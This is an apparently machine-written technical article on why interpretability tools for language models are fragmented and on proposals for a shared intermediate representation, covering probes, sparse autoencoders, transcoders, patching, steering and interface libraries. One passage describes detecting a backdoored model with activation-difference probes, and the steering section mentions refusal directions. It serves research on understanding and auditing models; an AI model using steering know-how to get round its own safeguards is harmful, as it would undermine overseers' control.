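# Fragmented interpretability tools and proposals for a shared intermediate representation

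## What interpretability tools read, and what an intermediate representation is

Interpretability researchers try to work out what neural networks, mostly large language models, compute between input and output. Developers choose the training procedure and the data, but nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows, and those rules end up spread over billions of numerical weights. Researchers have built many tools for examining these models, but most read one kind of component at one depth in the network and give results in their own units, which makes the results hard to compare or combine. Several groups have therefore proposed a common form that many tools could read from or translate into. Such a form is usually called an intermediate representation, a term from compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions.

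*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. Interpretability tools already differ at the first step, because they break networks into different kinds of parts.

### A transformer's forward pass

The transformer is the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a small conventional neural network. Neither module replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding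 AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, layer $\ell$ does this:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Applying the rule again and again from the first layer gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

where $h_0$ is the initial token vector. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each module.) So the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus everything that earlier modules have written. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the vector into one score,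 or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

The two modules do different jobs. Attention moves information between token positions. An attention module contains several heads, and each head computes a table of weights, its attention pattern, that sets how much each position takes from each other position:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

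Here $Q$ and $K$ are two linear projections of the residual stream and $d_{\text{head}}$ is their size, often 64 or 128. The head then uses those weights to take a weighted sum of a third projection across positions, and writes the result back to the residual stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, called neurons, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately.

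A site is a place where a tool can read or overwrite a value. The main sites in each layer are the residual stream after the layer, each head's attention pattern and output, and the MLP's input, neurons and output. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so even a tool that reads only the residual stream has 96 sites to choose from at each token. Sites also differ in whether their individual coordinates are arbitrary. Those of the residual stream are, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. MLP neurons are not arbitrary, because $\sigma$ acts on each one separately.

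### Six common tools

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from an activation, meaning the vector of values at some site. A linear probe computes

$$\hat y = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h_\ell + b_{\text{probe}})$$

and learns its weights from labelled examples. Success shows that the information is there to be decoded, which is weaker than showing that the model uses it. Even so, probes can be very good detectors. Barez and colleagues recount how MacDiarmid and colleagues, in 2024, took a model with a hidden backdoor and averaged its activations over "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference between the two averages picked out inputs that triggered the backdoor almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%), although the examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The logit lens, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability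 Agents* (2026) describes as projecting intermediate states into the model's output space, is a readout that needs no labels at all.

With a probe, the researcher has to name the property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for properties that nobody has named. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

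$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}\, z, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises having many active entries in $z$, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a direction in activation space, and researchers call it a feature if it tracks something recognisable. For a model with $d = 2{,}048$, an SAE eight times as wide would have a dictionary of 16,384 candidate features. Training usually holds the columns to unit length, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making $z$ any sparser.

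A transcoder has almost the same form and a different target. It reads the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output:

$$h^{\text{out}}_\ell \approx W_{\text{out}}\,z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h^{\text{in}}_\ell + b_{\text{in}})$$

An SAE on the MLP's output can describe only what came out. The transcoder's features stand in for the computation itself.

Unlike these three tools, which only observe the model, activation patching intervenes on it. It replaces the value at a set of sites $S$ with a reference value $\tilde h_S$, normally taken from a run on a different prompt, and measures how the output changes.

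$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

$M$ is a number computed from the output of the model $f$. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and $M$ is the logit for Paris minus the logit for Rome. $M$ is normally 5, but it falls to 1 when the layer-12 MLP's output is replaced with its output from a run on "The capital of Italy is". The score is then 5 − 1 = 4, which indicates that this MLP carries much of the information that distinguishes the two answers.

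Researchers repeat such tests over many components to find a circuit, a subgraph of the network's computation that they hold responsible for a given behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the paths that carry one node's output to another. Testing every edge separately is slow, so researchers often use edge attribution patching, which estimates all the scores at once from two forward passes and one backward pass by multiplying each change in activation by a gradient. To check a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. It rarely survives in full. According to Barez and colleagues, a typical circuit accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

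Steering also writes to the network, to change what it does. The usual method computes the difference $v$ between average activations on two kinds of example, such as refusals and compliant answers, and adds a multiple of it during the forward pass: $\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$.

| Tool | Usual site | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Residual stream at one layer | A label or score for a property chosen beforehand |
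| Sparse autoencoder | Residual stream at one layer; also attention or MLP outputs | A short list of active features |
| Transcoder | Input and output of one MLP | Features that approximate the MLP's computation |
| Activation patching | Any component, often a head or an MLP | The change in an output score |
| Circuit discovery | Many components across layers | A graph |
| Steering | Residual stream at one layer | Altered behaviour |

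### Two senses of "layer"

Writers on this subject use "layer" in two senses. One is depth in the network, as in layer 12 of 96. The other is the level of description, since the same network can be described as weights, activations, features, a circuit or a pattern of behaviour. "Level" is a clearer word for the second sense.

A probe and an SAE may both read the residual stream at layer 12 but return answers at different levels, with the probe giving a label and the SAE a list of features. Two SAEs at layers 12 and 13 work at the same level, but their dictionaries come from separate training runs, so feature 301 in one need not have a counterpart in the other. Barez and colleagues observe that even a single method, circuit discovery, may describe the same behaviour at different levels, as a graph of whole attention and MLP modules, of learned features, or of neurons.

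Layers may also be the wrong way to divide a model. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some representations in language models span several layers, and conclude that neurons, attention heads and layers are not natural units. A shared representation might therefore have to connect different layers, different levels, or both, and a proposal that does one would not necessarily help with the other.

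### The compiler analogy

Compilers once had a similar problem. A traditional compiler has a front end that parses the source language, an optimizer that improves the program, and a back end that produces instructions for a particular machine. Supporting $M$ languages on $N$ kinds of machine without shared parts takes $M \times N$ compilers, as Lattner explains in *LLVM*. If every front end instead translates into one common code representation, and every back end translates out of it, $M$ front ends and $N$ back ends are enough, for a total of $M + N$.

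LLVM, the compiler project that Lattner began in 2000, is the standard example. In LLVM's intermediate representation, a C function that returns the sum of two integers becomes the line `%tmp1 = add i32 %a, %b` followed by a return instruction. That line does not depend on C or on the processor that will run it. This independence also helps tools that inspect programs, which are more like interpretability tools than code generators are. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) inserts its monitoring code into the intermediate representation because a transformation written once there works for any source language and target machine.

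In interpretability, model architectures take the place of languages and tools take the place of machines. Most open models come through the HuggingFace Transformers library. According to *nnterp* (2025), each architecture in the library has its own naming conventions and internal structure, so a tool that reads the MLP output at layer 12 has to locate it separately in each one. Connecting the six tools above to 20 architectures with a separate adapter for each pair would take $6 \times 20 = 120$ adapters. With a common form in the middle, each architecture needs one adapter into it and each tool needs one adapter out, for a total of $6 + 20 = 26$. Adding a twenty-first architecture then takes one new adapter instead of six, and adding a seventh tool takes one instead of twenty. The common form reduces the number of adapters only when there are enough tools and architectures, since with two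 of each, both methods need four.

The same arithmetic applies between tools. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, complain that methods for finding, evaluating and using circuits live in separate repositories with incompatible file formats, so anyone combining them must write custom code for each pairing. Their library passes every circuit between tools as a shared typed record. Its thirteen discovery algorithms feed six diagnostics and seven applications, so direct connections would take $13 \times 13 = 169$ converters, while the shared record needs 26. So far the developers have validated seven of the thirteen algorithms only on GPT-2, a small and old model. They also note that scores for how faithful a circuit is depend on how the researcher disables the rest of the network, and that changing this one choice can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so putting two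 scores into the same file format does not make them comparable.

The analogy with compilers has limits. Chow, in *Intermediate Representation*, defines an IR as any data structure that can "represent the program without loss of information", so that the program still runs correctly. No readable description of a large network meets that standard today. The weights are lossless, but people can't read them. An SAE's features are more readable but leave a reconstruction error. An intermediate form that omits information also tends to bring back the dependencies it was meant to remove. Lattner gives the example of GCC, an older open-source compiler. At the time, its back end had to get debugging information from the source-level tree, so anyone writing a new front end had to learn both the tree and the intermediate form.

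Compilers never settled on one representation. GCC uses three (GENERIC, GIMPLE and RTL), and LLVM has at least two of its own. GIMPLE keeps high-level control structures that LLVM's IR breaks down into branches, and *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation* (2026) reports that no production-quality tool translates between the two. Chow argued in 2013 that the time was right for an industry standard, but doubted that a single one could serve both for distributing programs and for optimizing them. Compilers support the case for a shared representation inside one project with one clear purpose, but they are much weaker evidence for a universal one.

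### What people propose to share

The most modest proposal is to share access to the model, so that a request for a given site works the same way in every architecture. Libraries such as TransformerLens, NNsight and pyvene already do some of this, and the adapter count applies most directly to this kind of sharing. A more ambitious proposal is to share units. Crosscoders learn one set of features for several layers or several models, and attribution graphs trace how features of this general kind influence one another on a given prompt. Other researchers would share explanatory models, which are small causal models or programs whose predictions the network should match when someone intervenes on it. This relation is called causal abstraction.

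The remaining candidate is written findings, either in plain language or as structured records. Barez and colleagues point to a 2026 call by Lan and colleagues for a shared platform to track and audit interpretability claims across papers. Findings in plain language are easy to pool but also easy to confuse with one another. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) lists several methods that turn activations into text and cautions that they "measure different objects", so a report on what a modified model has learned must not be treated as a reading of the original model's live state.

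Another view, opposed to all of these, is that the field should not share a single representation. Barez and colleagues do not go that far, but their point that the methods rest on different assumptions, produce different types of explanation, and work best as complements can support it. On this view, forcing the methods into one form loses what each was good for, and the field would do better to keep several representations and translate between them when a question requires it.

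## Why each part of a network has its own tools

Some differences between interpretability tools come from incidental software choices, and a common interface could remove them. Others arise because the parts of a network perform different operations. The residual stream adds, attention multiplies and MLPs apply a nonlinearity, so a method that is exact for one may be only approximate for another.

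### Sums, products and thresholds

The residual stream is the easiest part to analyse because it is a sum. Apart from a final normalisation step, each logit is a linear function of the last residual vector, so the logit splits exactly into one direct contribution from each module. If the layer-3 MLP adds 2 to the logit for Paris and an attention head in layer 9 adds 1, together they add 3. Linear tools such as probes and steering vectors suit the residual stream for the same reason.

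Attention scores are products. Before the softmax, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{h_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, h_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices behind the projections $Q$ and $K$. If either vector is zero, the score is zero, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the score came from $i$ and how much from $j$. Researchers have to ask about pairs instead. With 50 active features at each position, the score splits into $50 \times 50 = 2{,}500$ terms, one for each pair, and an SAE's list of the features active at one position has no place for such terms.

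In an MLP, the nonlinearity means that the effects of features don't simply add up. For example, a neuron might have a bias of −1 and the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two features that each contribute 0.6 have no effect separately, since 0.6 − 1 is negative. Together they give 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and there is no unique way to divide that 0.2 between them. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the whole MLP with something easier to trace. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gemma Scope 2* that the direct connections between transcoder features become linear once the researcher freezes the attention patterns. This makes circuits much easier to follow, but it doesn't explain why the model attended where it did.

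The vectors at two sites may differ in length. Gemma Scope is a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released in 2024 for every layer of its open model Gemma 2. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues wanted to compare feature directions across sites, but Gemma Scope's attention SAEs work on vectors of 2,048 numbers and its MLP and residual-stream SAEs on vectors of 2,304. Cosine similarity requires vectors of equal length, so they trained their own attention SAEs on the attention module's final output. Even when the lengths match, the features can differ. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports this for SAEs on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output of the same layer.

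### Why a tool fitted at one depth fails at another

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and that in layer 5 the model represented "this text is French" along the direction (1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) reads a feature of strength 1 at full strength:

$$(1, 0)\cdot(1, 0) = 1$$

Modules in layers 6 to 12 also write to the stream when the text is French, and suppose that their outputs add up to (−0.4, 0.8). The direction in layer 12 is then (1, 0) + (−0.4, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8). This vector still has length 1, so the feature is as strong as before, but the probe now reads

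$$(1, 0)\cdot(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6$$

A detector with a threshold of 0.7 would miss it. And if layer 12 represents "this is a legal document" along (0.8, −0.6), the old probe would read 0.8 on English contracts, and the detector would label them French.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix. The logit lens applies that matrix at every depth, which makes its output unreliable in early layers and causes it to fail altogether on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The usual remedy, the tuned lens, trains a separate affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) for each layer. It gives better readings, but it replaces one general tool with a separate tool for each layer.

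Directions in real models often turn further than in the example above. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 models. At each layer, the concept's direction was the difference between average activations on sentences that express the concept and on matched sentences that do not. Henry then compared the directions at the start and end of the stretch of layers in which the model forms the concept. The cosine between them, which for unit vectors is the same quantity as the probe reading above, averaged 0.285, compared with 0.6 in the example. It was under 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 concept–model pairs. Estimation noise cannot explain this, since noise alone would leave the cosine at about 0.97. Henry is a single independent researcher who has withdrawn some claims from an earlier version, and the current version does not support the idea of one best layer for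 a probe. The layer just after a direction settles beat another layer at matched depth in only 53.3% of pairs, which is no better than chance.

Directions also drift in other measurements, but at different rates. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which covers models of 28 to 34 layers, reports that the cosine between a steering direction's versions at two layers is about 0.5 when the layers are two apart and close to chance when they are eight apart. But one direction, built from risk-taking personas, keeps a cosine of 0.4–0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found slower drift for mathematical concepts such as "group" and "metric space", with cosines of 0.88–0.90 between adjacent layers. Even at that rate, if each layer turned the direction independently,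 a cosine of 0.89 per layer would fall to $0.89^{10} \approx 0.31$ after ten layers.

Much of the drift that Gangloff measured comes from one linear map that the concepts share, so a single correction could undo much of it for all of them. In the risk-taking experiments, too, two directions tend to rotate together, keeping about the same relation to each other at every layer. The drift is also uneven. In the model studied in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes from layers 2–17 form one loosely aligned family and probes from layers 29–59 another. A probe trained anywhere from layer 26 onwards predicts well at any other layer in that range, but probes transfer poorly between the early and late halves. So a tool fitted at one later layer may need little adjustment to work at another, while a tool fitted in the early layers probably needs replacing for use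 in the later ones.

Even at one layer, the direction that best detects a concept may be a poor one for steering. Gangloff computed a vector for each concept by taking the average activation on texts about it and subtracting the average over all concepts, then compared this vector with the direction that most raises the logit of the concept's name. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the cosines for mathematical concepts ran from −0.06 to +0.11, and most were about what unrelated directions would give. For emotions, where steering works better, the average was only 0.06. Adding a mathematical concept vector changed the text only in a narrow range of strengths and only where the concept was already relevant. A shared format that stored one direction per concept would therefore have to record what each direction is for.

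### Dictionaries with no common index

SAEs have a further problem, which is that the numbering of their features is arbitrary. If a researcher swaps features 301 and 302 along with their weights, the reconstruction and the loss stay exactly the same. So nothing in training lines up one layer's dictionary with the next layer's. (Even two training runs at the same site can disagree.)

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, give an example from GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 24,576 SAE features per layer. Each of the first six layers has a feature for panic, and each version fires on almost the same tokens as the next, with correlations of at least 0.96. But the feature has a different number in each layer (21891, 19235, 20272, 18762, 17895 and 21017). The automatically written labels also vary, from "terms related to panic and anxiety"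 to "words related to a sense of urgency or crisis", so a search by label might not find all six.

Most features are less persistent than this one. Balcells and colleagues compared every pair of features in adjacent layers over 10 million tokens and counted a feature as passed on if some feature in the next layer correlated with it at 0.95 or more. By that test, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and about 80% do in the later layers. The missing features do not seem to be in the part of the activation that the next SAE fails to reconstruct, so the model has probably split them or merged them with others. Some new features behave like logic gates. For example, a layer-2 feature for Estonia almost never fires unless a layer-1 feature for Baltic places and another for place names both fire.

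The threshold of 0.95 is strict, and other criteria give a different picture. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched the Gemma Scope dictionaries through their weights, without running the model on any text. In its simplest form, their method looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that minimises

$$\sum_k \big\lVert w^{(A)}_k - w^{(B)}_{\pi(k)} \big\rVert^2$$

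where $w_k$ is the decoder column of feature $k$ and $A$ and $B$ are two layers. Activations grow with depth, and these SAEs absorb the growth in the threshold that each feature must pass before it counts as active, so the method first multiplies each column by its feature's threshold. A language model then judged whether the labels of paired features meant the same thing. From layer 10 onwards many did, and the similarity lasted for about five layers. Before layer 10 almost none did.

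Later layers are more stable in Gemma 2 but change the most in GPT-2 small. The tests differ as well as the models, since one uses correlations on text and the other uses a judge's view of machine-written labels. The failure in the early layers does not necessarily mean that the model is reorganising its features there, because at least some of the apparent turnover is an artefact of how the SAEs were set up. Gemma Scope's layer-2 SAE has about 141 active features on an average token and its layer-3 SAE has about 59, so one-to-one pairing between them cannot work well. When Balagansky and colleagues switched to SAEs with more even numbers of active features, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations better.

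Laptev and colleagues drop the requirement of a one-to-one pairing and ask where each feature comes from. They compare each feature in the residual stream after a layer with the features in the stream before that layer, in the MLP output and in the attention output, and take the highest cosine similarity in each. A feature with a close match in the earlier stream and none in the modules is inherited. One with close matches in both the stream and a module has probably been processed, and one that matches only a module is newborn. In Gemma 2, the share of newborn features from MLPs falls after layer 18 while the inherited share rises. Chaining these links from layer to layer gives a "flow graph" of a feature's history. The links are at least partly causal, since removing the closest predecessor from the activation switches the later feature off more often than removing one picked at random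 from the five closest.

Matching features by direction still misses most of the causes. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for triples in Pythia-160M, a small research model, in which a feature in the stream and a feature in the MLP output jointly predict a target feature in the next layer. They then removed the MLP feature and called the effect strong if the target moved by at least two standard deviations. A matching rule with a cosine cutoff of 0.7 would have missed 88.0% of the 38,125 strong triples, because their cosines were below 0.7 on both links. Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 still misses 62.1%. The rule is more reliable when it does find a match, because 70.2% of the triples with an MLP–target cosine of at least 0.7 had strong effects. In a larger model, Gemma-3-4B, the 0.7 cutoff missed fewer strong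 triples (53.6%), though Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates there. Each run covered a single pair of layers. Matching by direction seems to work well for tracking a feature that the model carries forward, but much less well for finding how the model computes a new one.

An obvious alternative is to train one SAE on every layer, so that there is only one list of features. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, did this for several language models, treating the activation at each layer as a separate training example. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over many tokens, most features were indeed active at several layers. On any single token, however, a feature was often active at just one layer, and which layer it was varied between tokens. Applying the tuned lens first, to bring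 the layers into more similar coordinates, did not obviously help. A common index makes it possible to ask whether a feature persists, but it does not make features persist. (Crosscoders, which give each feature a separate direction at each layer, are a more flexible remedy.)

### The price of covering every site

If each site needs its own dictionary, full coverage means training thousands of them. The largest open attempt is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models. It covers five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and a chat version. At every layer of all ten models, McDougall and colleagues trained the following:

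| Tool | Site | Dictionaries per layer |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Joined outputs of the attention heads, before the final projection | 4 |
| SAE | MLP output | 4 |
| SAE | Residual stream after the MLP | 4 |
| Transcoder | From MLP input to MLP output | 8 |

The four SAEs at a site combine two widths (about 16,000 and 262,000 features) with two levels of sparsity. The transcoders come in the same four combinations, each with and without an extra linear map that handles the part of the MLP's behaviour that needs no features. That makes 20 dictionaries per layer. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers, and therefore 1,240 dictionaries. The five model sizes have 188 layers in total, which gives 3,760 dictionaries, or 7,520 with the chat versions. The release also includes a wider range of SAEs and transcoders at four depths in each model, with up to a million features for the residual stream.

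Google DeepMind has not published how much computing power this took, but it reports in its release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. The ten models have about 89 billion parameters in total, so the tools have more than eleven times as many parameters as the models. Some of the work carries over between models, since the team made the dictionaries for the chat models by fine-tuning those for the pretrained models.

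Tools that span layers need even more parameters and computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features at each layer write to that layer and every later one, so $L$ layers need $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices. The 1-billion-parameter model has 26 layers and therefore needs 351, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders. A model with 62 layers would need 1,953. McDougall and colleagues used specialised code to reduce the growth in computation to roughly linear, but the parameter count still grows with the square of the depth. They released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest model sizes, and their crosscoders cover only four layers of each model.

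Much of the training compute goes to learning the same features again in different layers. To save training time, McDougall and colleagues tried to start their multi-layer models from features of the single-layer SAEs, but this picked "more or less the same concept" from several layers. Whenever they chose a feature, they had to exclude its closest match in each later layer. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same redundancy in Llama Scope, a suite of 256 SAEs for one Llama model, and adds that users have trouble telling which SAE to consult for a given input. One proposed fix, *ReSAE* (2026), uses an affine map to predict each chosen layer's activations from those of the previous chosen layer. The SAE then trains only on what the map failed to predict, so it doesn't need to encode inherited information again.

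Even full coverage of a network leaves researchers with separate tools. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual-stream SAEs at the four chosen depths for finding features connected to a behaviour and for steering, and the all-layer transcoders for tracing circuits. These have separate dictionaries, so a feature found with an SAE has no automatic counterpart in the circuit graph. One of the open problems that McDougall and colleagues hope others will solve is how to match features across adjacent layers.

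### Separate communities and separate yardsticks

One team built Gemma Scope 2 with one training method, and its dictionaries still do not match one another, so better coordination alone would not have prevented the tools from fragmenting. The field's history and incentives have probably made the fragmentation worse, though.

Separate communities did the early work on the internals of neural networks. Vision researchers visualised the filters of image classifiers and found that early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Language researchers, especially between 2016 and 2019, trained probes to test whether activations contained information about syntactic categories or semantic roles. Barez and colleagues write that people often treated these as separate lines of research even when the questions were related and the techniques similar. The communities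 have increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability", so this division is now a less important cause of separate tools.

Incentives still favour new methods over combined ones. In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewers accept papers for methodological novelty alone and may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". They also say that many papers present a technique without rigorously comparing it with the alternatives. Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method has to beat the old ones on an established benchmark, but interpretability has no agreed standard like this. Their evidence is mostly their own knowledge of the field. They give one relevant figure, that at least one reviewer called the work insufficiently actionable for 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop. That figure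 concerns usefulness, not fragmentation. Still, their account fits the pattern of many tools and few direct comparisons.

Benchmarks have begun to appear. MIB compares methods for locating circuits and causal variables. AxBench tested prompting and fine-tuning, which papers comparing only interpretability methods leave out, and found that they often steer models better than interpretability methods do.

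McDougall and colleagues say there is no consensus on a reliable metric for SAEs, and in their own results two common metrics lead to different comparisons between sites. The first is the share of an activation's variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and SAEs for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs score about the same on it. The second is how much the model's text predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, and residual-stream SAEs do consistently worse on it than the other two. A likely reason is that an error in the residual stream affects everything the model has computed so far, while an error in one module's output affects only one of the terms that add up to the residual stream. A score from one site may therefore mean something different at another.

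## The case for a common software interface to model internals

People who build interpretability software tend to want researchers to agree on how programs name, read and edit a network's internals before they agree on a theory. On this view, researchers with a common interface can keep arguing about whether features, circuits or causal models describe a network best.

A common interface looks feasible because most experiments need the same few operations. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) point out in *NNsight and NDIF* that researchers studying trained networks follow one pattern, inserting their own code between the steps of the network's computation. That code might train a probe, patch an activation or collect gradients, but it nearly always reads a value at some site and sometimes replaces it. Even so, according to *Interpreto* (2025), many explanation libraries cover only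 some methods or certain tasks.

### Reading layer 5 in GPT-2 and Llama

Suppose a researcher wants the residual stream after layer 5 (counting from 0). HuggingFace's versions of GPT-2 and Llama use different names for the list of layers. The first row of this table uses those original names, in NNsight library syntax. The other two rows use libraries that supply standard names.

| Library | GPT-2 | Llama |
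|---|---|---|
| NNsight, original names | `model.transformer.h[5].output` | `model.model.layers[5].output` |
| nnterp | `model.layers_output[5]` | `model.layers_output[5]` |
| TransformerLens 3 | `cache["blocks.5.hook_out"]` | `cache["blocks.5.hook_out"]` |

nnterp gets its names from a small dictionary for each architecture. For GPT-2, the dictionary turns `h` into `layers` and `attn` into `self_attn`. For Llama, it only has to move `model.layers` up to `layers`.

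A program that looks up a module GPT-2 doesn't have will stop with an error. Inconsistent return values are worse than inconsistent names because the bugs they cause can go unnoticed. Llama layers in HuggingFace used to return a tuple (a group of values) whose first item was the residual stream, so interpretability code selected item `[0]`. Since version 4.54 of the Transformers library, Llama and Qwen layers have returned the residual stream by itself, as a tensor (an array of numbers). According to *nnterp*, this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

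Suppose an experiment runs four prompts of ten tokens each through a Llama model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. The residual stream is then a 4 × 10 × 4,096 tensor. Under the old version, `output[0]` was the whole tensor. Under the new one, it is a 10 × 4,096 slice that belongs to the first prompt. A line that sets `output[0][:]` to zero used to erase the stream for all four prompts and now erases it only for the first. If erasing the stream lowers a score by 4 on each prompt, the measured average drop falls from 4 to 1. The code doesn't crash, and a quick test on a single prompt would not reveal the bug, because the slice would then contain the whole stream.

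nnterp's accessors return the tensor whichever form the layer uses. The library also runs tests whenever it loads a model. They check that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to 1 and that editing a value changes the model's output. These tests caught the 4.54 change on the first day. The inconsistency itself remains, and it can occur within a single model. In nnsight 0.8.4, from November 2026, a GPT-2 layer's output is a plain tensor, but its attention module still returns a tuple.

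When *nnterp* came out, its standard names covered the inputs and outputs of layers, attention modules and MLPs, but queries, keys and individual MLP neurons were still future work. Attention weights were available for some architectures through a slower implementation of attention. That access can break if HuggingFace renames an internal variable. The tests that run when a model loads are only sanity checks, so a subtly wrong mapping could pass them.

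### Rewriting the model or wrapping it

TransformerLens, which dates from 2022, originally loaded each model's weights into its own transformer implementation. Every model then had the same parts with the same names, so an analysis written for one would run on another.

But supporting a new architecture meant reimplementing it inside the library, so support lagged behind the models people wanted to study. Larson (2026), the project's primary maintainer, describes this in *TransformerLens 3.0* as the biggest problem with the earlier versions. A copy may also differ from the original, in which case findings about the copy may not carry over. Two programs for the same formula can round differently, and a mistake in the copy can go unnoticed if the text it generates still looks sensible. Larson calls any divergence from the HuggingFace version "a latent source of bugs", and *nnterp* also warns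 of numerical mismatch, though neither reports how large the differences are.

TransformerLens 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, reverses the design by keeping the HuggingFace model and wrapping it in an adapter. The adapter maps the model's modules onto standard components, such as attention, MLPs and normalisation, and attaches hooks (functions that run whenever the model reaches a certain module) at uniform places. As in the compiler arrangement, each architecture needs only one adapter. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families, and version 3.0 supports 48 architectures, which cover about 9,000 models. A verification suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the original model.

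Even with common names, two researchers can read `blocks.5.hook_out` in the same model on the same prompt and get different numbers, if only one of them uses the weight processing that older versions of TransformerLens applied by default. This processing alters a model's weights on loading, in ways that leave its predictions unchanged but simplify some analyses. One step subtracts the mean from every vector that a module writes to the residual stream. GPT-2's predictions stay the same because its normalisation step subtracts the mean anyway. But a vector (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, −1, 0), so a probe that reads the first coordinate gets 1 instead of 3. Version 3 leaves the weights alone unless the user asks for the old processing, which the TransformerLens migration guide lists as the biggest change in behaviour.

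### Experiments as graphs and files

A program that reads a model's internals normally has to run on the same machines as the model. This is a serious obstacle for the largest open models, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs about 1 TB of GPU memory. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, although much stronger open models were available. They suspect engineering barriers are part of the reason.

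Their remedy is to turn the experiment into data that another machine can run. As they originally designed it, NNsight records the user's code as an "intervention graph". The model is a graph of values $V$ and operations $A$, and the experiment is a smaller graph of values $V'$ and operations $A'$. Two kinds of edges connect them:

$$\text{getters: } \mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \text{setters: } \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

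A getter passes one of the model's values to one of the user's operations, and a setter passes a result back to the model. The combined graph must have no cycles, so an experiment can't read layer 20 and use the result to change layer 10 in the same pass.

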